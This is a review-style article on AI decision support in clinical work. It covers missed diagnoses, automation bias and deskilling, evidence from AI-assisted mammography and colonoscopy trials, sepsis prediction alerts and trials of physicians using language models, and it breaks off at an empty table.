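# Automated decision support, checklists and clinicians' skill: missed findings, deskilling and the design of AI-assisted clinical work

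## What are missed findings, decision support, checklists and deskilling?

A missed finding is an abnormality or diagnosis that was detectable but that the clinician did not record or act on. For example, an endoscopist may miss a small growth in the bowel, a radiologist may mistake a faint tumour for normal breast tissue, or a ward team may not consider an infection. Hospitals use two main remedies. Automated decision support is software that flags a finding, estimates a risk or suggests a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, who then decides. A checklist is a written list of things to look for or questions to ask. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), and its spread has revived an old worry about automation, that people who hand part of a task to a tool may get worse at doing that part themselves. This loss of skill is usually called deskilling.

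Researchers count missed diagnoses as a type of diagnostic error, which *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as a missed opportunity to establish a correct and timely diagnosis. For that study, two internists independently reviewed the records of adults admitted to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022, taken in random order, using a standard 13-item form. Of 347 patients, 52 (15%; 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%) had at least one diagnostic error, and 43 of those 52 came to some harm. Earlier studies had put the rate at 5% to 13% of outpatients and 5% to 23% of inpatients, often in high-risk groups such as intensive care patients. All such figures depend on judgements made after the event. The two Swiss reviewers initially agreed on an error in only 18 patients,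 and they settled most of the other cases in discussion with senior colleagues.

### How clinicians miss findings

To catch an abnormality, a clinician has to look in the right place, notice something unusual there, and correctly judge what it is. A miss can happen at any of these steps.

Kako, Iwaya and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and causes of post-endoscopy Barrett's neoplasia*, give a clear example of a place that nobody examined properly. They studied patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 31 patients at six Japanese hospitals, doctors had diagnosed a cancer or an advanced precancer 7 to 36 months after an endoscopy that had not identified it. For 9 of the 31, no picture from the earlier endoscopy covered the area where the growth later appeared. In one of these patients, the endoscopist had taken four pictures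 of a long stretch of altered lining and spent less than a minute on it. A year later, that stretch contained a cancer.

In the other 22 patients, the growth was visible in the earlier pictures. One picture showed a reddish, slightly raised patch that the endoscopist did not diagnose as a growth. Twelve months later it had become a tall ridge of cancer. This is an example of a visible finding that the clinician did not recognise, although a picture proves only that the patch passed in front of the camera.

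Eye tracking can help show whether someone looked at a finding they missed. Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, showed still images from colonoscopies to seven trainee endoscopists and four medical students. The images contained 25 polyps, most of them flat and hard to see. Participants searched each image for 12 seconds and then marked anything suspicious. They had looked directly at 65.6% of the polyps they missed and had never looked at the other 34.4%. Among the trainees alone, the share of missed polyps they had looked at was 73%. No experienced endoscopists took part, so the proportions may differ for them.

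A clinician can also notice a finding and misjudge it. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe a 43-year-old woman whose screening mammogram in 2015 showed specks of calcium in the right breast. The radiologist saw them and called them benign. In 2020 a different radiologist noted that the specks had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, which by then measured 4.5 cm. In the Japanese hospitals, endoscopists had similarly attributed about four in ten of the visible growths to inflammation.

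It is hard for an observer to tell whether a clinician failed to recognise an abnormality or misjudged it. In an early experiment described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine used gaze time to separate the two. They tracked radiologists' eyes during a search for lung nodules on chest X-rays. If the gaze rested near a missed nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, they classed the miss as a recognition failure, and if it rested there longer, as a decision failure. By this rule, about 30% of errors came from never looking, 25% from recognition and 45% from decision. A single cut-off is crude, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

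Clinicians sometimes miss a second abnormality after finding the first. *Medicolegal Pitfalls in Management of Shoulder Dislocations* describes an emergency physician who found a fracture at the top of a patient's upper arm and sent the patient home without noticing that the shoulder was also dislocated. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for this tendency to search less carefully, or stop searching, once one abnormality has explained the symptoms. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

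The older name may mislead, however. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. In another, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. So readers often keep searching after the first finding and look at the second, but fail to recognise it, perhaps because the first still takes up their attention.

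How common each kind of miss appears to be depends on the study method. In a widely used classification of radiology errors, reproduced in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, 42% of errors are failures to see a visible finding, 22% are satisfaction of search, and only 9% are faulty reasoning, far below the 45% for decision errors in the chest X-ray experiment. The difference is probably because the classification came from looking back over cases. A written report does not show whether the radiologist considered a spot and dismissed it, so such a case will usually count as a failure to see it.

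### What software and checklists do

Decision support software supplies either a cue or an answer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) supplies cues by marking suspected abnormalities on an image or live video. For instance, it may draw a box around a possible polyp while the endoscopist withdraws the camera. Other systems give an answer, such as a cancer-risk category for a mammogram or a list of likely diagnoses from a large language model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that this difference matters because cues are easier to check. A clinician can check a box by inspecting the spot inside it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, since no trial in the review tested it.

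An AHRQ brief describes diagnostic checklists as reminders of the correct steps (AHRQ is the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality). A checklist contains no information about the individual patient, so the clinician still has to do the looking and the thinking. A content checklist names specific things to look for or diagnoses to consider, while a process checklist contains general prompts such as "what else could it be?". Chotai and colleagues' list of common blind spots on a mammogram would serve as a content checklist. It includes the area behind the nipple, the inner half of the breast and the strip next to the chest muscle.

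The two remedies therefore suit different misses. CADe can draw attention to a polyp that the endoscopist has in view but does not recognise, but it cannot mark bowel that the camera never showed. Kako and colleagues note that reducing misses of this second kind takes different software, which tracks the areas the endoscopist has covered. A list of blind spots can prompt a radiologist to check a neglected corner of the image, but it will not make a faint tumour there easier to recognise.

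Designers can also make clinicians think or commit to a judgment before they see or accept advice, which is called cognitive forcing. A radiologist might, for example, have to enter a reading before the software's marks appear.

### How researchers measure misses

An invented example shows how the standard measures in screening studies relate. Suppose 1,000 women have a screening mammogram. Radiologists call back 22 of them for more tests, and 6 of these have cancer. Two of the women they cleared are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next mammogram is due. That makes 8 women with cancer and 992 without.

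| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test picks out | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the test clears | 976 of 992, or 98.4% |
| Recall rate | Share of everyone screened who has to come back for more tests | 22 of 1,000, or 2.2% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a negative test and before the next one is due | 2 per 1,000 |

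These numbers are of the same order as those Sánchez gives for a large Swedish screening trial. No single row is enough to judge a reader or a tool. A radiologist who recalled every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a gain in detection means little without knowing how many healthy women were recalled.

Interval cancers are a useful check because screening did not catch them, but not all of them are missed findings. Some grow quickly and were not yet visible at the time of the test. To tell the two groups apart, radiologists have to review the earlier images, as the researchers in Japan did with their endoscopy pictures.

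Colonoscopy has its own measure, the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. If an endoscopist examines 200 patients and finds adenomas in 60 of them, the ADR is 30%, however many adenomas each patient has. Ahmad and colleagues note that the ADR predicts the risk of interval bowel cancer.

The ADR does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other 140 patients also had an adenoma. An endoscopist's ADR can also fall because the patients were younger or healthier that month. To count misses more directly, researchers examine the same patient twice in a row and count the adenomas found only the second time. A meta-analysis of 43 such studies, cited in *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*, found that a single colonoscopy misses 26% of adenomas and 9%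 of advanced ones.

### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, despite other evidence. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, as when an endoscopist overlooks a flat polyp that the software didn't mark with a box. In an error of commission, the clinician abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice. For example, a radiologist who was inclined to call a mass suspicious accepts the software's classification of it as benign.

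Automation bias occurs while the tool is on, whereas deskilling, the loss of a skill that the clinician already had, shows only when the tool is off. One can occur without the other. A radiologist whose skill is intact may still defer to a wrong suggestion, and an endoscopist whose skill has declined may still get excellent results for as long as the software works. The two may well be linked, but Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, found that some authors treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its consequence.

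Two related terms apply mostly to people in training. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the task during training. Natali and colleagues call much the same problem "upskilling inhibition". A trainee who has always read mammograms with the software's marks switched on has no earlier unaided performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare such trainees with others who learned without the software. Mis-skilling means learning a tool's errors as if they were correct practice. If the software regularly marks a harmless fold of tissue as suspicious, a trainee may come to call such folds suspicious even when working alone.

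### Four measurements for a full evaluation

A study that set out to capture all of these effects would need to measure four things:

1. Unaided performance before exposure, meaning how well clinicians do the task before they start to use the software.
2. Performance with the tool. Set against unaided performance, it gives the immediate benefit.
3. Performance when the tool is wrong. If clinicians do worse on these cases than they would have done alone, the difference is the cost of automation bias.
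4. Unaided performance after exposure. A fall from the starting level is the sign of deskilling, provided that a comparison group or some other check rules out different causes, such as a change in the patients.

The last of these requires an AI-off session, a planned period of work or simulation with the software disabled, which clinicians can use for practice or for measurement. Results obtained with the tool cannot replace results from such a session. Greengrass points out that good performance with help is a poor guide to what a person has learned, because help often removes the effort that makes learning last.

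Most studies report only clinicians' performance with the tool and unaided performance, measured either at the start or in a comparison group. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Of these, 33 measured performance with the tool, but only 13 separated the cases where its advice was right from those where it was wrong. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics.

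Even fewer studies measure how clinicians later perform without the aid. The 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review of deskilling were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies that measured physicians' unaided performance after they had worked with AI, and found one. It compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced CADe.

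## Does automated detection reduce missed findings in screening and endoscopy?

The best trials of detection software come from breast screening and colonoscopy. In both fields, clinicians usually find more abnormalities with the software than without it. The evidence that they also miss fewer dangerous ones is stronger for breast screening than for colonoscopy.

### How AI-supported reading of mammograms works

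In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Software can reduce this work by sorting the mammograms into those that need two readers and those that need only one, which is called triage. It can also mark suspicious areas on the image. A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), combined the two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the steps:

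1. A commercial program, Transpara, analyses the images and gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings place about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads an examination that scores 1 to 9. Two radiologists read one that scores 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start but first reads the images without marks. At the end of the reading, if the score is 8 or more, the radiologist turns on marks that show suspicious areas, each with its own score.
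4. The radiologist then clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers the case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

Reading the images before seeing the marks is a form of cognitive forcing. However, radiologists could see the risk score throughout, and the researchers meant it to influence them, hoping that high scores would help them overlook fewer cancers and low scores would reduce needless recalls.

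The radiologists were told to recall women whose examinations the software rated in about the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of this group.

### What the MASAI trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard double reading without AI, and later excluded 19. The sixteen radiologists who read the mammograms knew which group each woman was in. Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's detected cancers and reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

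| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
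| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not yet grown into the surrounding tissue). With AI support, radiologists found more invasive cancers of 2 cm or less (226, compared with 168 without it) but a similar number of larger ones (44, compared with 48).

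A higher detection count does not by itself prove that fewer cancers were missed. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the detection rate without sparing anyone a late diagnosis. Interval cancers are a stronger test because they come to light after a clear screening result, so radiologists cannot improve the figure by recalling more women with harmless growths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, points out in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive.

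On this test, AI-supported reading did at least as well as double reading. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the result met that standard. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but the researchers present these figures as descriptive only.

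The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the calculation included only known cancers, of which screening detected 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, so the control group probably had about 65 more that nobody had yet diagnosed. Some of those would appear at the next screening round, and others might never cause symptoms.

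The trial provides only limited evidence about missed cancers. AI support added 76 detections but reduced interval cancers by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the least threatening kind, which is somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or directly measure overdiagnosis.

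MASAI also compared two whole ways of working. It provides strong evidence that this system, usually with a single radiologist, can replace two radiologists without AI. It does not isolate the effect of the AI's marks, because more than nine in ten women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

Studies elsewhere mostly agree, with smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, and detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. It also reports that in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI left detection about the same. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in routine practice, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall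 rate. The German study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

MASAI tested one AI system on one make of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, so less experienced readers might get different results, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*.

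Experience with an earlier generation of mammography software is a reason for caution. Most American clinics adopted it in the 2000s, after early studies found that it increased cancer detection. Large comparisons in routine practice later found that radiologists who used it detected no more cancers than those who did not.

### How CADe works during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides the camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining. Computer-aided detection runs during the withdrawal. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions* (Spada, Cesaro and colleagues, 2026) describes GI Genius, a widely used device that its developers trained and tested on videos of 2,684 confirmed polyps.

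The device analyses the live video as the camera moves. When part of the picture resembles a polyp, it draws a green box around the spot and beeps. The endoscopist looks more closely and decides whether the box contains a polyp or something harmless, such as a bubble or a fold. If it is a polyp, the endoscopist usually removes it, and a pathologist examines the tissue. The polyp counts as an adenoma only if the pathologist confirms it.

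The first trials reported large gains in ADR. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the ADR was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. In a trial by Repici and colleagues, it was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, reports the pooled results of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, in which the ADR averaged 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it.

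In the six trials that measured missed adenomas directly, endoscopists missed 35% of adenomas without the software and 16% with it. This is the clearest evidence that CADe reduces misses, but the measure gives a tiny adenoma the same weight as a large one. The results may also be biased, because endoscopists can see whether the software is on and may search harder in one group than in the other.

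### The Veterans Health Administration study

Studies outside controlled trials, however, had generally found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CADe), as Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. They tested CADe in routine practice at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA).

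The VA installed GI Genius at randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023. A study compared 42 of these facilities with 97 that did not have the device, using colonoscopy records from before and after installation. The study assigned each control facility a random date to separate its "before" and "after" periods. The analysis covered 816 endoscopists and more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

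The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities, so the equipped facilities gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the controls. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with CADe available (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%).

CADe increased the detection of adenomas but made no significant difference to the detection of other lesions, including cancers and sessile serrated lesions, which are precancerous growths that are often flat and hard to see. Withdrawal time did not change, so slower examinations probably do not explain the extra adenomas.

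GI & Hepatology News reports in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that endoscopists at every starting level improved by similar amounts with the software, including those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Dominitz had expected it to help weaker endoscopists most. Among endoscopists whose detection rates began below 40%, 55% reached 40% at facilities with the software, compared with 20% at control facilities.

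The study measured the effect of having the device in the room. The researchers had no record of whether the endoscopist switched it on for a given patient, so the effect of using it may be larger. They also had no data on polyp size. The VA nevertheless found the results convincing enough to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

### Trials that found little or no gain

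Several randomised trials have had weaker results. In one at five German private practices, real-time assistance from the EndoMind system did not significantly raise the adenoma detection rate. According to ReachMD, the trial analysed 914 patients, and the endoscopists were experienced.

A second German trial, CADLY2, tested CADe in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions* (2026) reports that the software did not produce the improvement in ADR that the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. The endoscopists worked at expert centres and were already very thorough. Their withdrawal time averaged about 15 minutes, according to *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* (GI & Hepatology News).

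Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, tested another system, DEEP2, in 1,407 patients. Endoscopists found more adenomas per colonoscopy with the software (0.74 against 0.60). The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was also higher (42.9% against 38.9%), but not significantly so. The benefit appeared only in community clinics, although the researchers made that comparison after the trial and most of their patients came from such clinics.

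Some of these results conflict less with the VA study than they seem to. A trial of about 900 patients can reliably detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the ADR, but it will usually miss a rise of 4 or 5 points. The 4-point difference in the DEEP2 trial is close to the VA figure. A real gain of about this size would produce a mix of positive and negative trials.

### Why the benefit varies

Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An endoscopist who inspects the bowel slowly and thoroughly may leave little for the software to find, which could explain the result in Lynch syndrome. Yet strong endoscopists at the VA gained as much as weak ones, so a high starting ADR does not rule out a benefit. The early trials may also have overstated the gain if endoscopists in their control groups had already come to rely on the software.

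False alarms are another possible cause. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief and often caused by bowel contents or irregularities in the lining. Each one draws the endoscopist's eye to a harmless spot. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the VA study, half thought the device gave too many false alarms, though nearly 78% liked using it.

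An endoscopist who finds the alarms distracting can switch the software off. This happens less in a trial, where the protocol requires its use for certain patients. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists after a concealed randomised trial of CADe and found that their habits differed by career stage:

- Early-career endoscopists relied on the software most. They often responded to every alert, even for very small polyps that might not matter, and felt less afraid of missing something.
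- Mid-career endoscopists did their own search and kept the software as a safety net. They learned to ignore false alarms and consulted the alerts when they were unsure about an area.
- Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it. They found the boxes distracting and doubted that the software found important polyps they would have missed. Some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

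Barkun and colleagues describe these habits as degrees of delegation, meaning how much of the search the endoscopist hands over to the software. None of the 13 relied on it entirely. The researchers suggest that delegation is more consistent in trials than in everyday practice, which would explain why the benefits are easier to see in trials.

The idea is plausible, but 13 interviews cannot establish it, and the researchers did not link the habits to detection rates. The VA study also gives it little support. If senior endoscopists commonly switched the software off, they should have gained less from it than their junior colleagues, but the effect in that study did not vary with years of experience. One possible reason is that VA endoscopists used the software more. About three-quarters of those surveyed said they had it on for more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, although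 people who like a device may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Small growths and cancer outcomes

Most of the extra adenomas that endoscopists find with CADe are small. Spada and colleagues' Italian trial included 1,009 people who had a colonoscopy because a screening test had found blood in their stool. The ADR was 67.6% with the software and 59.8% without it. Endoscopists found 247 more adenomas in the CADe group, 238 of them smaller than 5 mm.

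The trial's main outcome was the share of patients with an advanced adenoma, one that measures at least 10 mm or has other features that make cancer more likely. This share was almost the same in the two groups, at 21.3% with CADe and 20.5% without. In the 44 pooled trials, the share of patients with an advanced growth of any kind rose slightly with CADe, from 11.5% to 12.7%. CADe may therefore help endoscopists find a few more dangerous growths, but far fewer than the rise in the ADR suggests.

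Small adenomas can still matter because some eventually become cancers. The main argument for CADe relies on the finding that patients of endoscopists with a high ADR have a lower risk of later bowel cancer. But an endoscopist who finds many adenomas unaided may also clean the bowel better, inspect more of it and notice more serrated lesions. Software that mainly adds tiny adenomas to the count may therefore raise the ADR without reducing cancer risk as much.

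None of the 44 trials measured cancer cases or deaths. Bretthauer and colleagues therefore relied on a computer model that simulated ten years of follow-up for people screened in their sixties. For every 10,000 people, the model predicted:

- 71 bowel cancers with CADe and 82 without it, a difference of 11, with a range of uncertainty from 35 fewer to 17 more
- 13 deaths from bowel cancer with CADe and 15 without it, a difference that could also go either way
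- 635 more people who would need follow-up colonoscopies because of what the endoscopist had found

On these estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The model also assumes that a higher ADR lowers cancer risk to the extent seen in earlier comparisons of endoscopists, which is the point in dispute.

An analysis of American health records appears to offer more direct evidence. Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues compared about 1.6 million patients who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019 with a matched group from 2022–2025, when AI was coming into use. Cancer appeared 6 to 36 months after the colonoscopy in 0.21% of the earlier group and 0.11% of the later one, according to GI & Hepatology News in *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026).

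This is weak evidence for CADe. The researchers compared two periods, during which screening guidelines and quality programmes also changed, and Butt describes the result as an association. Patients examined in 2024 or 2025 could not have completed 36 months of follow-up by the time of the report, which may have lowered the later figure. The records show adenomas in only 3.6% of the later group, compared with about half of VA patients, so they leave out most of what endoscopists found.

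A large trial under way in Europe that randomises groups of patients or centres should provide better evidence on the devices' value, according to an editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

### What the gastroenterology societies recommend

Expert panels have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends CADe for screening and for follow-up of patients who have had polyps. Its panel voted 13 to 6 in favour in December 2024, but the recommendation is weak, meaning that the benefits and harms are closely balanced and patients and clinicians may reasonably choose either way. The panel thought most well-informed patients would accept more follow-up colonoscopies for a small chance of avoiding cancer.

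A *BMJ* guideline panel, whose evidence review the European society used, came to the opposite view. It made a weak recommendation against routine use because the burdens were likely and the benefits uncertain.

The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy. *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accepts that CADe improves the adenoma detection rate but rates the evidence on cancer cases and deaths as very uncertain. Healio (2025) reports that the association's guideline also warns of overdiagnosis, since most polyps found in colonoscopy are tiny and unlikely to become cancer. The association tells clinicians not to feel obliged to use CADe, and it plans to revise the 2025 guideline within one to two years of publication.

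A second US body, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (2026), has drafted guidance on CADe and invited comments until 5 July 2026. The draft covers the detection of advanced adenomas, serrated lesions and cancers as well as the ADR.

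## Does decision support help with diagnosis and treatment decisions that have no image to mark?

Most medical decisions have no image for software to mark. A doctor diagnosing or treating a fever works from the patient's history, an examination and test results. Software that supports these decisions has to offer a conclusion, such as a high risk of sepsis or a likely diagnosis of lupus, and checking the conclusion can take as much reasoning as reaching it.

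### Alerts from fixed rules

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance, such as showing an alert when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites evidence that decision support can reduce medication errors in hospitals by up to 81%, but also that clinicians may override more than 90% of alerts. People who see many false alerts develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss alerts out of habit, including the occasional one that matters.

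Rules work best where everyone agrees on the right action. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so the rise can't all be credited to the software. The rules did little for patients whose problems didn't match one of the trees.

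### What a sepsis alert means on a ward

Risk models cover more patients than fixed rules because they combine many facts from the record into one score. The best-known example predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Patients do better with early treatment, but the first signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

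*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's sensitivity was 33%, and its positive predictive value, the share of patients with an alert who had sepsis, was 12%. The table scales the paper's counts to 1,000 hospital stays.

| Group of patients | Number per 1,000 stays |
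|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 66 |
| Had an alert | 181 |
| Had an alert and sepsis | 22 |
| Had an alert but no sepsis | 159 |
| Had sepsis but no alert | 44 |
| Had an alert and sepsis, and clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 5 |

Staff would therefore have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The last row is arguably the most important, because it shows that clinicians were already treating most of the 22 patients whom the model correctly identified. An alert could have prompted earlier treatment for only about 5 of the 181 patients with alerts. Each assessment also takes effort, since a risk score doesn't show the nurse or doctor where to look.

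Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. In effect, the model was trained to predict which cases clinicians would recognise.

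These results come from the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

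Even the better model therefore produces mostly false alarms, partly because sepsis is uncommon. Counting every alert makes the burden look heavier, since one patient can trigger many. In another test of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Accuracy figures don't show whether patients benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Many such comparisons are open to bias, however. In one well-known study reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, fewer patients died if staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts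 with more nurses.

Randomised evidence is thinner, and the results are mixed. In a Thai trial reported in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes two other randomised evaluations, one that found lower mortality and one that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

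### Trials of language models on written cases

A sepsis model estimates only each patient's risk of sepsis, but a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and produces ordinary prose, can suggest a diagnosis or treatment plan for almost any case.

In a trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that 26 were fully qualified and 24 were still in specialist training. Half of the physicians could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

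One suggested reason the physicians gained so little from a model that did so well is that they typed in short questions when they could have pasted in the whole case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested this with chat logs from two trials. Some physicians copied entire cases and others searched for single facts, but neither approach led to higher scores. The problem may have been how physicians used the answers.

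GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have mostly found a benefit. In the first of these, which still used GPT-4 but set a different task, Goh's group asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

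*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured way of working with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 82% or 85%, depending on which went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of that gain might have come from having a second look at the questions.

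| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
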